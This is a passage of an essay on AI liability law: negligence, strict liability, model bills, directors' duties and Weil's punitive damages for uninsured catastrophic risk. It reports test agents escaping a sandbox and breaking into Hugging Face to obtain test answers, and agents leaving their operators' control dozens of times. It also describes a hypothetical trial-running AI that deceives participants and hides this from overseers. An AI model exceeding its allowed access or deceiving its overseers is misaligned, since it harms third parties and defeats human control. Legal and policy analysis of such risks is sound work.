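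Jurors could conclude from those dates that OpenAI was careless even if they didn't understand how the models work. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes a similar point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). She says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without examining the car's data.

California is relying on the same warnings. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

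OpenAI identified itself as the source, published the damaging evidence and can afford to pay. Few victims of an AI accident would have all three advantages. A less open company might neither identify itself nor publish the evidence, and the victim would then have to force the company to hand it over.

In negligence cases, courts also focus on how carefully someone carried out an activity, not on whether they should have undertaken it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines hitting somebody with his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. In the Hugging Face case, a court would ask whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, but probably not whether it should have trained a model so good at hacking. With self-improving AI, the dangerous decision may be the decision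 to start, and a company could take every customary precaution afterwards and still lose control.

### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts already apply this rule to dynamite and tigers because they are abnormally dangerous, and several lawyers argue that it should apply to advanced AI for the same reason.

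Many American courts decide such cases with the help of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 520 lists six factors:

- whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm to people or their property
- how likely it is that the harm will be great
- whether some risk remains even with reasonable care
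- how far the activity is from being a matter of "common usage"
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs the six factors together, so a plaintiff can win without meeting all of them. Mondaq's article applies them to the summer's break-ins and concludes that the answer is clear, but each factor is more open to argument than that conclusion implies.

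The number of incidents is good evidence of a high risk of some harm. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Great harm is harder to show, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have to rely on what might have happened if the agents had targeted something like critical infrastructure. A plaintiff could also point to the danger of an intelligence explosion, but a judge would then have to accept a forecast that researchers disagree about.

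The kind of harm also matters. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, supports strict liability but admits that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Data theft and financial loss are therefore a poor fit, but a system that cut the power to a hospital would meet this requirement because it would threaten physical injury.

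The third factor is awkward for both sides. Weil thinks the break-in shows that a substantial risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable precautions. But if OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by acting on the June alarm, reasonable care would have been enough. Stronger evidence of negligence would therefore weaken this part of Hugging Face's case for strict liability. Hugging Face could plead both claims in the alternative, but the same jury might hear them.

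OpenAI answered California's suit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That helps show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests that nobody in the industry knows how to make the activity safe. The British tests are better evidence for strict liability than either American break-in, because they had no containment that could fail and the agents still went beyond their task.

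"Common usage" may be the hardest obstacle to strict liability. Cars kill many more people than dynamite does, but driving is so common that negligence governs it. Whether AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Many people use chatbots and agents, but very few companies train the most capable models. A court that looked only at training would probably find it uncommon, just as blasting is uncommon even though many people use tunnels. This point is decisive under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, where no activity in common usage can be abnormally dangerous.

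Self-improving AI may become common. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about company boards, points out that coding agents let software firms of any size run systems that modify their own code. It gives the example of a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its scheduling software overnight. If thousands of ordinary businesses did this, a court could decide that self-improvement had become common usage, and victims would again have to prove negligence just as the danger became widespread.

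Location matters less for software than for explosives. Blasting is safer in a desert than in a city, but an AI agent with internet access can reach networked computers almost anywhere. A sealed test environment is the closest equivalent to the desert, but the one OpenAI used turned out to be escapable.

On the last factor, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. OpenAI could also argue that it ran this test to find out how dangerous its models were. But according to Mondaq's article, Hugging Face never agreed to be a test case. Strict liability would still allow the test, but OpenAI would have to pay for the damage, as a firm does when it blasts a useful tunnel.

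The law on animals suggests a compromise. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) proposes grading AI agents by how controllable and how dangerous they are, much as people distinguish a pit bull from a Pomeranian. Under the traditional American rule, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the animal's attacks, while a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous. By analogy, a developer might become strictly liable once it knew its agents had escaped before. OpenAI had seen signs of such escapes weeks before the break-in.

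### The case for keeping negligence

Calo thinks negligence law can still push AI companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence should also become easier to prove as accidents accumulate. He told a reporter that showing someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to the Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directs.

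A negligence verdict also gives other companies more guidance than a strict liability verdict, which would establish only what the accident cost. If a jury found that OpenAI should have stopped its test on 27 June, every developer would know what to do after a similar alarm.

Shavell identified a further advantage of a negligence rule for the largest disasters. A firm too poor to pay full damages may still buy a safeguard if doing so frees it from liability. This works only if the court knows which safeguards a careful firm would have used.

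Weil doubts that anyone yet knows what precautions a careful AI developer should take. In 2024, Anthropic wrote to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall helped cause it. Weil noted that the same letter called best practices in AI safety a subject of original research. A company could follow all of them and still release something dangerous when it should have waited. Strict liability would give it a reason to wait, as long as it could afford the damages.

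Strict liability would let the victim get compensation without proving fault, but punitive damages normally also require outrageous conduct. Weil wants courts to consider punitive damages in cases like Hugging Face's, and a plaintiff who asked for them would still need evidence like the ignored alarm unless legislators changed that rule too.

### Bills that would change the rule

Legislators could settle the argument over section 520 by statute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted two model bills for American states: the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, of July 2026, and its companion, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that follow a different principle, which Weil supports.

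Weil observes that most existing or proposed AI regulation applies only once a company deploys a system externally. An intelligence explosion could begin before that, while a company was using AI for its own research, so it matters whether a liability rule also covers models used only internally.

| Law or bill | Status | What the victim must prove | Reaches models used only inside the company? |
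|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force in California | An ordinary claim, but the company cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Yes |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | Introduced | The AI did something that would be a tort if a person did it | Yes, on the principle Weil describes |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | The AI caused catastrophic harm | Probably |
| Product liability bill | Model bill | The AI was defective and caused harm | Unclear |

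Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, a developer is liable, even if it was careful, when its AI does something that would be a tort if a human did it and no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. This is narrower than the rule for dynamite, because the developer would owe nothing for harm that a person could have caused without being at fault. It is broader than an employer's liability for its employees, because it applies even if the AI was pursuing a goal of its own instead of its assigned task. If the bills applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would probably have to pay, because a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

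The ARCH Act declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run, a figure each state could change. They would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, from one event or within 12 months
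- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A company would have a weak argument that the word "and" excludes a model it never released. The clause that sets the strict liability standard covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and does not require the developer to have released it.

These thresholds exclude most of the near misses that Hanson wants to charge for. Hugging Face's loss would be far below them. The Act also does not multiply damages, and a firm worth $50 billion would still lose at most $50 billion in a trillion-dollar disaster. For that firm, the Act would mainly affect accidents costing between about $1 billion and $50 billion. The Act leaves smaller accidents to existing law, and the firm could not pay in full for larger ones.

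The product liability bill has no such minimum. A frontier model would count as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The victim would have to show a defect, and the court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, whether the safety measures were reasonable and whether the developer had tested it properly before deployment. Much of this resembles a negligence inquiry. But developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years after deployment or release, and if they couldn't produce them, the court could draw conclusions against them.

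It is unclear whether the bill covers a company's internal use of a model. The bill counts someone who runs a model for their own use as a "deployer", which would seem to include OpenAI during its test. But state product liability law usually concerns goods that a business has sold or supplied to others, and the bill doesn't expressly change that.

### When several companies build on one model

Several companies may help build and deploy an AI agent. Suppose company A trains a model, company B adapts it into a shopping agent, and company C, a retailer, deploys the agent. The agent then causes $10 million of harm.

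If the model was defective and all three companies helped cause the harm, the product liability bill would make them jointly and severally liable. The victim could collect the whole $10 million from any one of them, and that company could then recover the others' shares. Suppose the court put 60% of the responsibility on A, 30% on B and 10% on C, and B was bankrupt. If the victim collected everything from A, A could recover $1 million from C and would bear the other $9 million. This protects the victim from B's bankruptcy and gives A a reason to be careful about who builds on its model.

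A could avoid liability by proving that B had substantially altered the model in a way A could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning, meaning extra training to adapt a model to a task, would not count.

The ARCH Act puts all its liability on frontier developers. If the accident were catastrophic, A would be strictly liable. B and C would face only claims under other laws, unless B was also a frontier developer. The institute's reason is that large developers use contracts to pass their liability on to customers who have little ability to test the models. Both bills would void those contract terms. Lior agrees that the leading labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but she thinks the companies that host and deploy a model may also deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. A retailer that gave an agent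 unlimited access to its bank account would be an obvious candidate for a share of the liability.

Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lose control over what others do with it. Under the ARCH Act they would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model and its descendants for five years. Weil points out that publishing an advanced model might also help rivals catch up, and that a leading lab might then rush to release something dangerous. The lab's victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the weights, so no such rule would cover this risk.

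AI that does AI research creates another gap in liability. Suppose company D uses company A's model to design and write the training code for a new system, which then escapes. D's system is not a modified copy of A's, so it is doubtful that A belongs to the "chain of development" under the ARCH Act, even if A's model did most of the design and coding. D would be liable, but it might be a small company with few assets to lose.

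### Suing the directors

Shareholder lawsuits are another way to hold the people who make the decisions liable. Most leading American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company a duty of oversight, established in the 1996 Caremark case. Directors can be personally liable if they made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

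*The Ungovernable Machine* applies this duty to companies that use self-improving AI, defined as systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so with each round, and face little human review. A board that let such a system run without asking whether anyone logged or approved the changes might have breached its duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against an ice-cream maker's directors, who had no board-level system for monitoring food safety, the risk most central to the business. The post argues that control of a self-improving system could be just as central to an AI company. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty to corporate officers, so the executive who designed the system could also owe it.

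Shareholders bringing these claims must allege specific facts showing that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Delaware courts dismissed a suit over the 2020 cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds because the shareholders had not done so. Shareholders would have the strongest case against an AI company if its directors approved a design after someone told them it would make the system impossible to monitor. Directors would also risk liability if they ignored an internal report that a system had begun erasing its own logs.

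A California law, SB 53, could make it harder for boards to plead ignorance. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. A board that knowingly disregarded those duties would look worse than one that had made a poor business decision.

A shareholder suing OpenAI's directors would have to show that they knew of warnings like the June alarm, which staff dealt with themselves, or that they had no system for hearing about them. After the break-in, OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. If its agents escape again, those briefings will make it harder for the directors to claim that they weren't warned.

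These suits partly address Polinsky and Shavell's worry that shareholders and customers pay for a company's misconduct while the people responsible pay very little. But the shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, and any money they win goes to the company. If Hugging Face never sues and no government obtains a large penalty, OpenAI will have smaller losses that its shareholders could try to recover from the directors. When *The Ungovernable Machine* was written, nobody had brought such a case over self-improving AI.

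## Gabriel Weil's damages for risks that did not materialise

Under either negligence or strict liability, a victim who wins ordinarily recovers only the amount of the loss. Hanson would multiply that amount according to the number of warning signs. Weil would have the court estimate how much catastrophic risk the developer took and charge the developer for that risk.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) describes damages for risks that did not materialise as a way to impose early the liability that nobody could enforce later. Under his proposal, a developer whose system has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction should expect to pay a millionth of what extinction would cost. Courts would add that sum to the damages for near misses, even without the malice or recklessness that American law now requires for punitive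 damages. A revised version is due out in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, according to a footnote in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Sharing out the uninsurable harm

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. Some participants fall seriously ill and sue. Weil thinks the developer was lucky that the harm wasn't worse. The system's only goal may have been to finish the trial, or it may have understood too little about its situation to attempt anything more ambitious, but the people who deployed it couldn't have been sure of that.

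Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives figures for the example. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

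The participants receive equal shares because they suffered equal injuries. Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a formula for the general case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

where

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct (a sum of money, unlike the N in Hanson's formula)
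- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages
- CT is the total harm, small enough for the developer to pay for, that its conduct could be expected to cause
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the harms in CT.

The elasticity measures how much preventing this kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2.

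The elasticity depends on which precautions the jury considers. In the clinical trial, having a nurse phone every recruit to confirm consent would prevent most of the injuries but leave the system as deceptive as before, so the elasticity would be close to zero. Training that made the system generally honest would have an elasticity much closer to 1. Weil means the precautions companies would tend to take if they expected large awards. In the AXRP interview, he lists what a lab could do after tests suggest that a model is misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The lab could train away the fault it noticed, which is cheap but almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. It could also go back to an earlier version and retrain, or wait until researchers have better tools. A jury would have to judge which of these the company would have chosen.

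Suppose the clinical trial system also miscalculated some doses and caused another $10 million of harm. The elasticity is 0.8 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing errors, so the average is 0.5. The total would still be $2 billion, of which the people it deceived would share $1.6 billion and the people harmed by the dosing errors would share $400 million.

The elasticities therefore affect how the plaintiffs divide the money, but not how much the developer pays. If dosing errors were the only foreseeable harm from the system, their victims would share the whole $2 billion, even though preventing those errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe. This fits poorly with Weil's aim of concentrating punitive damages on the accidents most closely tied to the catastrophic risk.

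The elasticity matters less if juries can estimate N well, because the developer can then reduce its payments by making a catastrophe less likely, even if it has just as many accidents. If juries can only guess at N, the developer's main way to pay less is to have fewer accidents, which makes a catastrophe less likely only if the elasticity is high.

Each participant in the example receives 200 times what they lost, which again raises the worry about a "being harmed bounty". Weil suggests that legislators could divert part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

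### An $81 billion risk

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. With a world population of eight billion, the first risk adds 100 expected deaths and the second adds 8,000. Weil does not finish the calculation, but at $10 million a life, 8,100 expected deaths come to $81 billion. If the developer could have expected three near misses of similar size, the punitive damages for each would be $27 billion.

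Nearly all of that money depends on the one in a million figure, which is also the harder of the two to estimate.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, including the other 100 | N | Award for each of three near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,100 | $801 billion | $267 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,100 | $81 billion | $27 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 900 | $9 billion | $3 billion |

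The value of a life is also open to argument. According to Vox, Weil's paper puts the figure for a one in a million chance of extinction at $61.3 billion, based on a conservative estimate of extinction's cost. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each would raise the figure to $80 billion, and that counts only people alive now.

Existing law could produce a much lower figure. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for their own losses from a death, but nobody can sue for the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, because there would be no surviving relatives and no medical bills. He doubts a court that accepted the rest of his argument would award nothing, but he would like legislators to change the rule.

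Dividing N by the expected number of near misses prevents a developer from lowering its expected punitive damages by reducing near misses alone. Suppose the developer finds a superficial fix that halves the expected number from 3 to 1.5 but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. Each award doubles to $54 billion, so the expected total stays the same. Under a fixed charge for each near miss, the fix would have halved the developer's expected payments.

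However, the court has to work from the harm it would have expected beforehand. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but then says that estimating it really means finding out how much harm the system did, because the developer will presumably withdraw the system after the accident. Expected and actual harm can differ greatly. In the clinical trial example, the developer pays $2 billion after the accident. If such an accident had only a one in ten chance of happening, the developer could have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge for the whole risk, the court would need to award $20 billion, for the same reason that Polinsky and Shavell divide harm by the chance of being held liable.

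### Collecting the award

Weil uses the larger kind of award in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He considers a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 billion. He supposes that $1 trillion is the most anyone could insure, and so the largest award a court could collect. For such awards to cover the expected harm, a near miss would need at least a 1% chance of happening (1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion), which is ten times the chance of the catastrophe.

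The same reasoning applies to disasters of any size. In his Noema essay, Weil says punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they probably couldn't address the most extreme harms.

A limit of $1 trillion is generous, since Weil says that current policies tend to have limits of about $10 billion. A firm worth $50 billion could pay one of the $27 billion awards out of its own assets, but a second would bankrupt it. If a court could collect only $10 billion for each near miss, it would collect $30 billion from three, a little over a third of the $81 billion risk.

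Weil replies that a partial charge may be enough if safety is cheap. With $30 billion at stake, a safeguard that halved both the number of near misses and the catastrophic risk would save the developer $15 billion, so the developer would buy it if it cost less than that. But a safeguard that halved the catastrophic risk and left the number of near misses unchanged would save the developer nothing, because each award would fall from $27 billion to $13.5 billion, which is still more than the court could collect.

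Weil accepts that damages would not work for the largest risks. At $10 million a life, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $4 quadrillion. He would want a regulator that could ask a court to stop a company from training or deploying a system that risky. His damages are therefore most useful to people who think a single system's chance of ending humanity is around one in a million, and of little use to those who think it is 5%.

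### How a jury would reach the number

In an American trial, the judge would decide whether punitive damages were available, and the jury would normally decide how much to award. Weil expects the developer's experts to testify that the accident had little to do with any larger danger, and the plaintiffs' experts to testify that it could easily have been far worse. Jurors already set dollar amounts for pain and suffering in much the same way.

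The jury would decide how a reasonable person, knowing what the developer knew or should have known, would have assessed the system's risks when the developer chose to train or deploy it. It would not have to decide how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Several assessments of the system's risks may be reasonable, and Weil would let the jury choose among them.

He suggests building the estimate from tests of the system. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that it is able to do so, and another the chance that it would if it were able. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system could design a dangerous virus, and a one in 10,000 chance that it would if it could. The chance of both is one in 100,000. If the resulting pandemic would cost $10 trillion, this adds $100 million to N. The total is a minimum, because nobody can think of every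 way things might go wrong.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked what the clinical trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that it depends mostly on the system's abilities. The risk was large if the system could have done something like build a bioweapon and just happened to have no goal beyond finishing the trial, but it may have been small if the system lacked such abilities. He would also consider evidence such as deception, breadth of ability, resistance to shutdown and capacity for self-modification, all of which resemble conditions on Hanson's list.

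The accident shows that something was wrong with the system, but the developer did not know that when it made its decision. Weil therefore says in his paper that experts may use the accident to choose which dangers to examine, but should not raise their risk estimates because it happened. In the AXRP interview he is slightly less strict, and allows that the way a system failed can show what its developer should have known. Jurors may find either instruction hard to follow after weeks of hearing how an AI system tricked people into taking a dangerous drug.

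A developer might also prefer not to know how dangerous its system is. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, warns that the threat of liability discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If a company tested its model thoroughly and found a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, that finding would be the plaintiffs' best evidence against it. Basing liability on what the developer *should* have known reduces this problem, but the plaintiffs would then have to show what the developer would have found if it had run the tests.

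Weil does not expect juries to be accurate. He argues that their errors do no harm as long as the errors are not biased in one direction, because a company decides how careful to be based on what it expects to pay. But bias is plausible, since shocked jurors may set N too high, and jurors who regard human extinction as science fiction may set it at zero.

Even if juries' errors are unbiased, a company that cannot pay the highest awards will expect to pay too little. Suppose the right award is $27 billion, but nine juries in ten would award nothing and the tenth would award $270 billion. The average award is correct, but a firm worth $50 billion could lose at most $50 billion, so it would expect to pay only $5 billion.

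### An open estimate or a fixed formula

Weil considers Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary. He sees no good reason to weight the eight conditions equally or to use their number as an exponent, and says the result is only "loosely correlated" with the risk. He would rather base damages on a direct estimate of the risk, even though that estimate will be rough.

In the clinical trial example, the system was an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deliberately deceived people, so it meets three of Hanson's conditions. With M at $1 million and F at 3, the developer would owe $297 million for $10 million of harm under Hanson's approach, compared with $2 billion in punitive damages under Weil's. If tests showed that the chance of catastrophe had been 0.002% instead of 0.2%, Weil's punitive damages would fall to $20 million, but Hanson's total would not change.

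If the participants had instead lost $100 million, Hanson's total would rise to $2.7 billion. Weil's would stay at $2 billion, as long as the court based the shares on the harm the system actually did. Weil's approach also deals better with the shopping agent whose $2,000 mistake would cost its owner $9 million under Hanson's formula, because an agent with no realistic chance of causing a catastrophe has an N close to zero.

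Weil's formula makes damages hard to predict. It gives an exact answer if N and the elasticities are known, but he admits that estimating them is really hard. He would welcome a simpler formula that approximated his own and used quantities a jury could estimate more easily. An expert could present such a formula at trial, or legislators could write it into a statute and require juries to use it. At the time of his 2024 AXRP interview, he didn't think anyone had the technical knowledge to devise one.

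### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Weil argued that courts should consider punitive damages in such cases, scaled to the uninsurable risk. He wrote that the same escape could have led to an attack on critical infrastructure, causing more harm than OpenAI could pay for.

Weil conceded that "perhaps the risk here was small", since the models seemed to be pursuing only the answers to their test. But he argued that developers cannot guarantee their agents will always have such narrow goals. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and the models had escaped their test environment, so their narrow goals were the only remaining protection.

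Weil did not suggest a figure. If a jury decided that the test had carried a one in a million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, N would be $1 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the jury put the chance at one in 1,000, N would be $1 billion. The facts available so far give a jury little basis for choosing between these probabilities.

The date as of which the jury assessed the risk might matter a great deal. Weil wrote before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings in its August report. OpenAI could reasonably have believed that the environment was sealed when it first set up the test. By the time it resumed testing on 7 July, it had seen agents use the internet without permission, and a reasonable developer would have put the risk higher. A plaintiff would therefore want the jury to treat the decision to resume as the one that created the risk.

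### Trout's objections

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises four objections to Weil's proposal. The first is that it is too novel. Nobody has used punitive damages in this way, the awards might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the change would affect all of tort law, not just cases about AI.

Weil agrees that awarding damages for risks that did not materialise would be a big change. He thinks state courts have the power to make it but doubts that they will do so on their own. Courts did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's approach, and he notes that they are much more prestigious than he is. He relies more on legislators, but admits that when they change tort law they almost always limit liability. He is less worried about the effect on other fields, because other activities with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power, mostly come under detailed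 regulation that already displaces lawsuits. He also points to criminal law, which punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injury.

Trout's second objection is that accidents associated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil accepts that this is possible, but answers that his proposal does not strictly need any near misses, as long as companies consider one likely enough to be worth preventing.

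The third objection, from Trout, is that courts would improvise risk estimates that vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lends some support to this, describing AI catastrophes as risks whose probability is very uncertain and will stay so for some time. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk's size, even if nobody states it. A jury makes that estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, whereas a regulator has to make it before anything goes wrong.

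That is a good reply to people who prefer detailed safety rules, because regulators need to know what to require as well as how large the risk is. But it conflicts with Weil's own rule that experts should not raise their estimates because of the accident. A jury that follows this rule gains much less from having seen the system fail. It would still have the records and internal warnings that a lawsuit uncovers, which a regulator might never see.

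Finally, Trout thinks punitive damages would send developers a very indirect and noisy signal, and that some might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Lawyers could indeed be a good investment. If a developer facing a $27 billion award spent $100 million on lawyers and experts who persuaded the jury to cut the award by a tenth, it would save $2.7 billion in damages. Weil hopes the threat of damages would give cautious people inside AI companies a financial argument to use against their colleagues. But to win that argument, they would have to convince the company that a jury would notice the safer design, perhaps years later.

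### A tax on risky models

Trout would require anyone training a model above a certain size to pay the government a fee in advance for each training run, based on the risk of various disasters. He describes the scheme as a form of government insurance that can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others.

Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, he would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would survey far more independent experts than developers, and might ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

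Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax and likes such taxes in general, but he thinks one would suit AI poorly. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure and every tonne does the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, he expects that victims will often know which system harmed them, but that two systems of the same size may carry very different risks, so a tax on size would charge a careful company as much as a careless one. He prefers a "misalignment tax", which is his description of the damages he proposes. He adds that if governments could measure a model's risk accurately before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

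Developers would pay Trout's fee even if no accident ever exposed the risk, and would know the amount before they started training. But he recommends basing it partly on the computing power used in training, so two companies that used the same amount would pay the same fee unless the survey included separate questions about each. Trout himself makes this criticism of the fees that nuclear plants paid for government cover, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely.

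## Proving that a system was improving itself

Self-improvement is one of the eight conditions in Hanson's formula, and Weil would have a jury consider a system's capacity for it when estimating the risk. Under either proposal, the plaintiff has to prove what was happening inside an AI company. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on the subject, nearly all of it from the companies or from people they had given access.

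A court could ask whether AI did the research, whether that made progress faster, and whether people could still have stopped it. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. AI agents might write all of a company's code while the company waits for more computing power, so progress doesn't speed up. The pace of progress might double while engineers check and approve every change. An agent that has never done research might still escape. Hanson's scenario requires AI to be doing the research, progress to be speeding up, and people to have lost the ability to intervene.

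### Whether AI did the research

The simplest measure is the amount of work the agents do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But that figure measures running time, and an agent can spend all day on an idea that fails. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and that people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

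Completed tasks are better evidence. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them generally rose from January to July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. It measured difficulty by estimating how long each task would have taken a person.

OpenAI's lawyers could still raise several objections to treating this as proof that AI did the research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably favour those they expect an agent to complete. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. These objections would not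 help OpenAI much if its records showed that agents had done the particular work that went wrong.

METR's time horizon is better known, but it measures what a model can do rather than what it has done. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, tests the model on the same tasks, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure had risen to as much as 16 hours when METR tested Anthropic's Mythos model.

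Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that every task has to be one a computer can score, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. Even an exact figure would not show whether the model had ever worked on its developer's training code. It would mainly help show what the developer should have expected the model to be able to do.

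A defendant might prefer to cite a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment with a similar result. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat the record in a competition where volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record was already highly optimised, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% reduction.

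These results are evidence that AI cannot yet replace the best researchers. They are weaker evidence that it cannot improve itself, because research often advances in small steps. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, an average of a little over 4% each. Epoch and METR also tested publicly available models, whereas an accident may involve a considerably better unreleased model.

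### Whether research by AI sped up progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and is based on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

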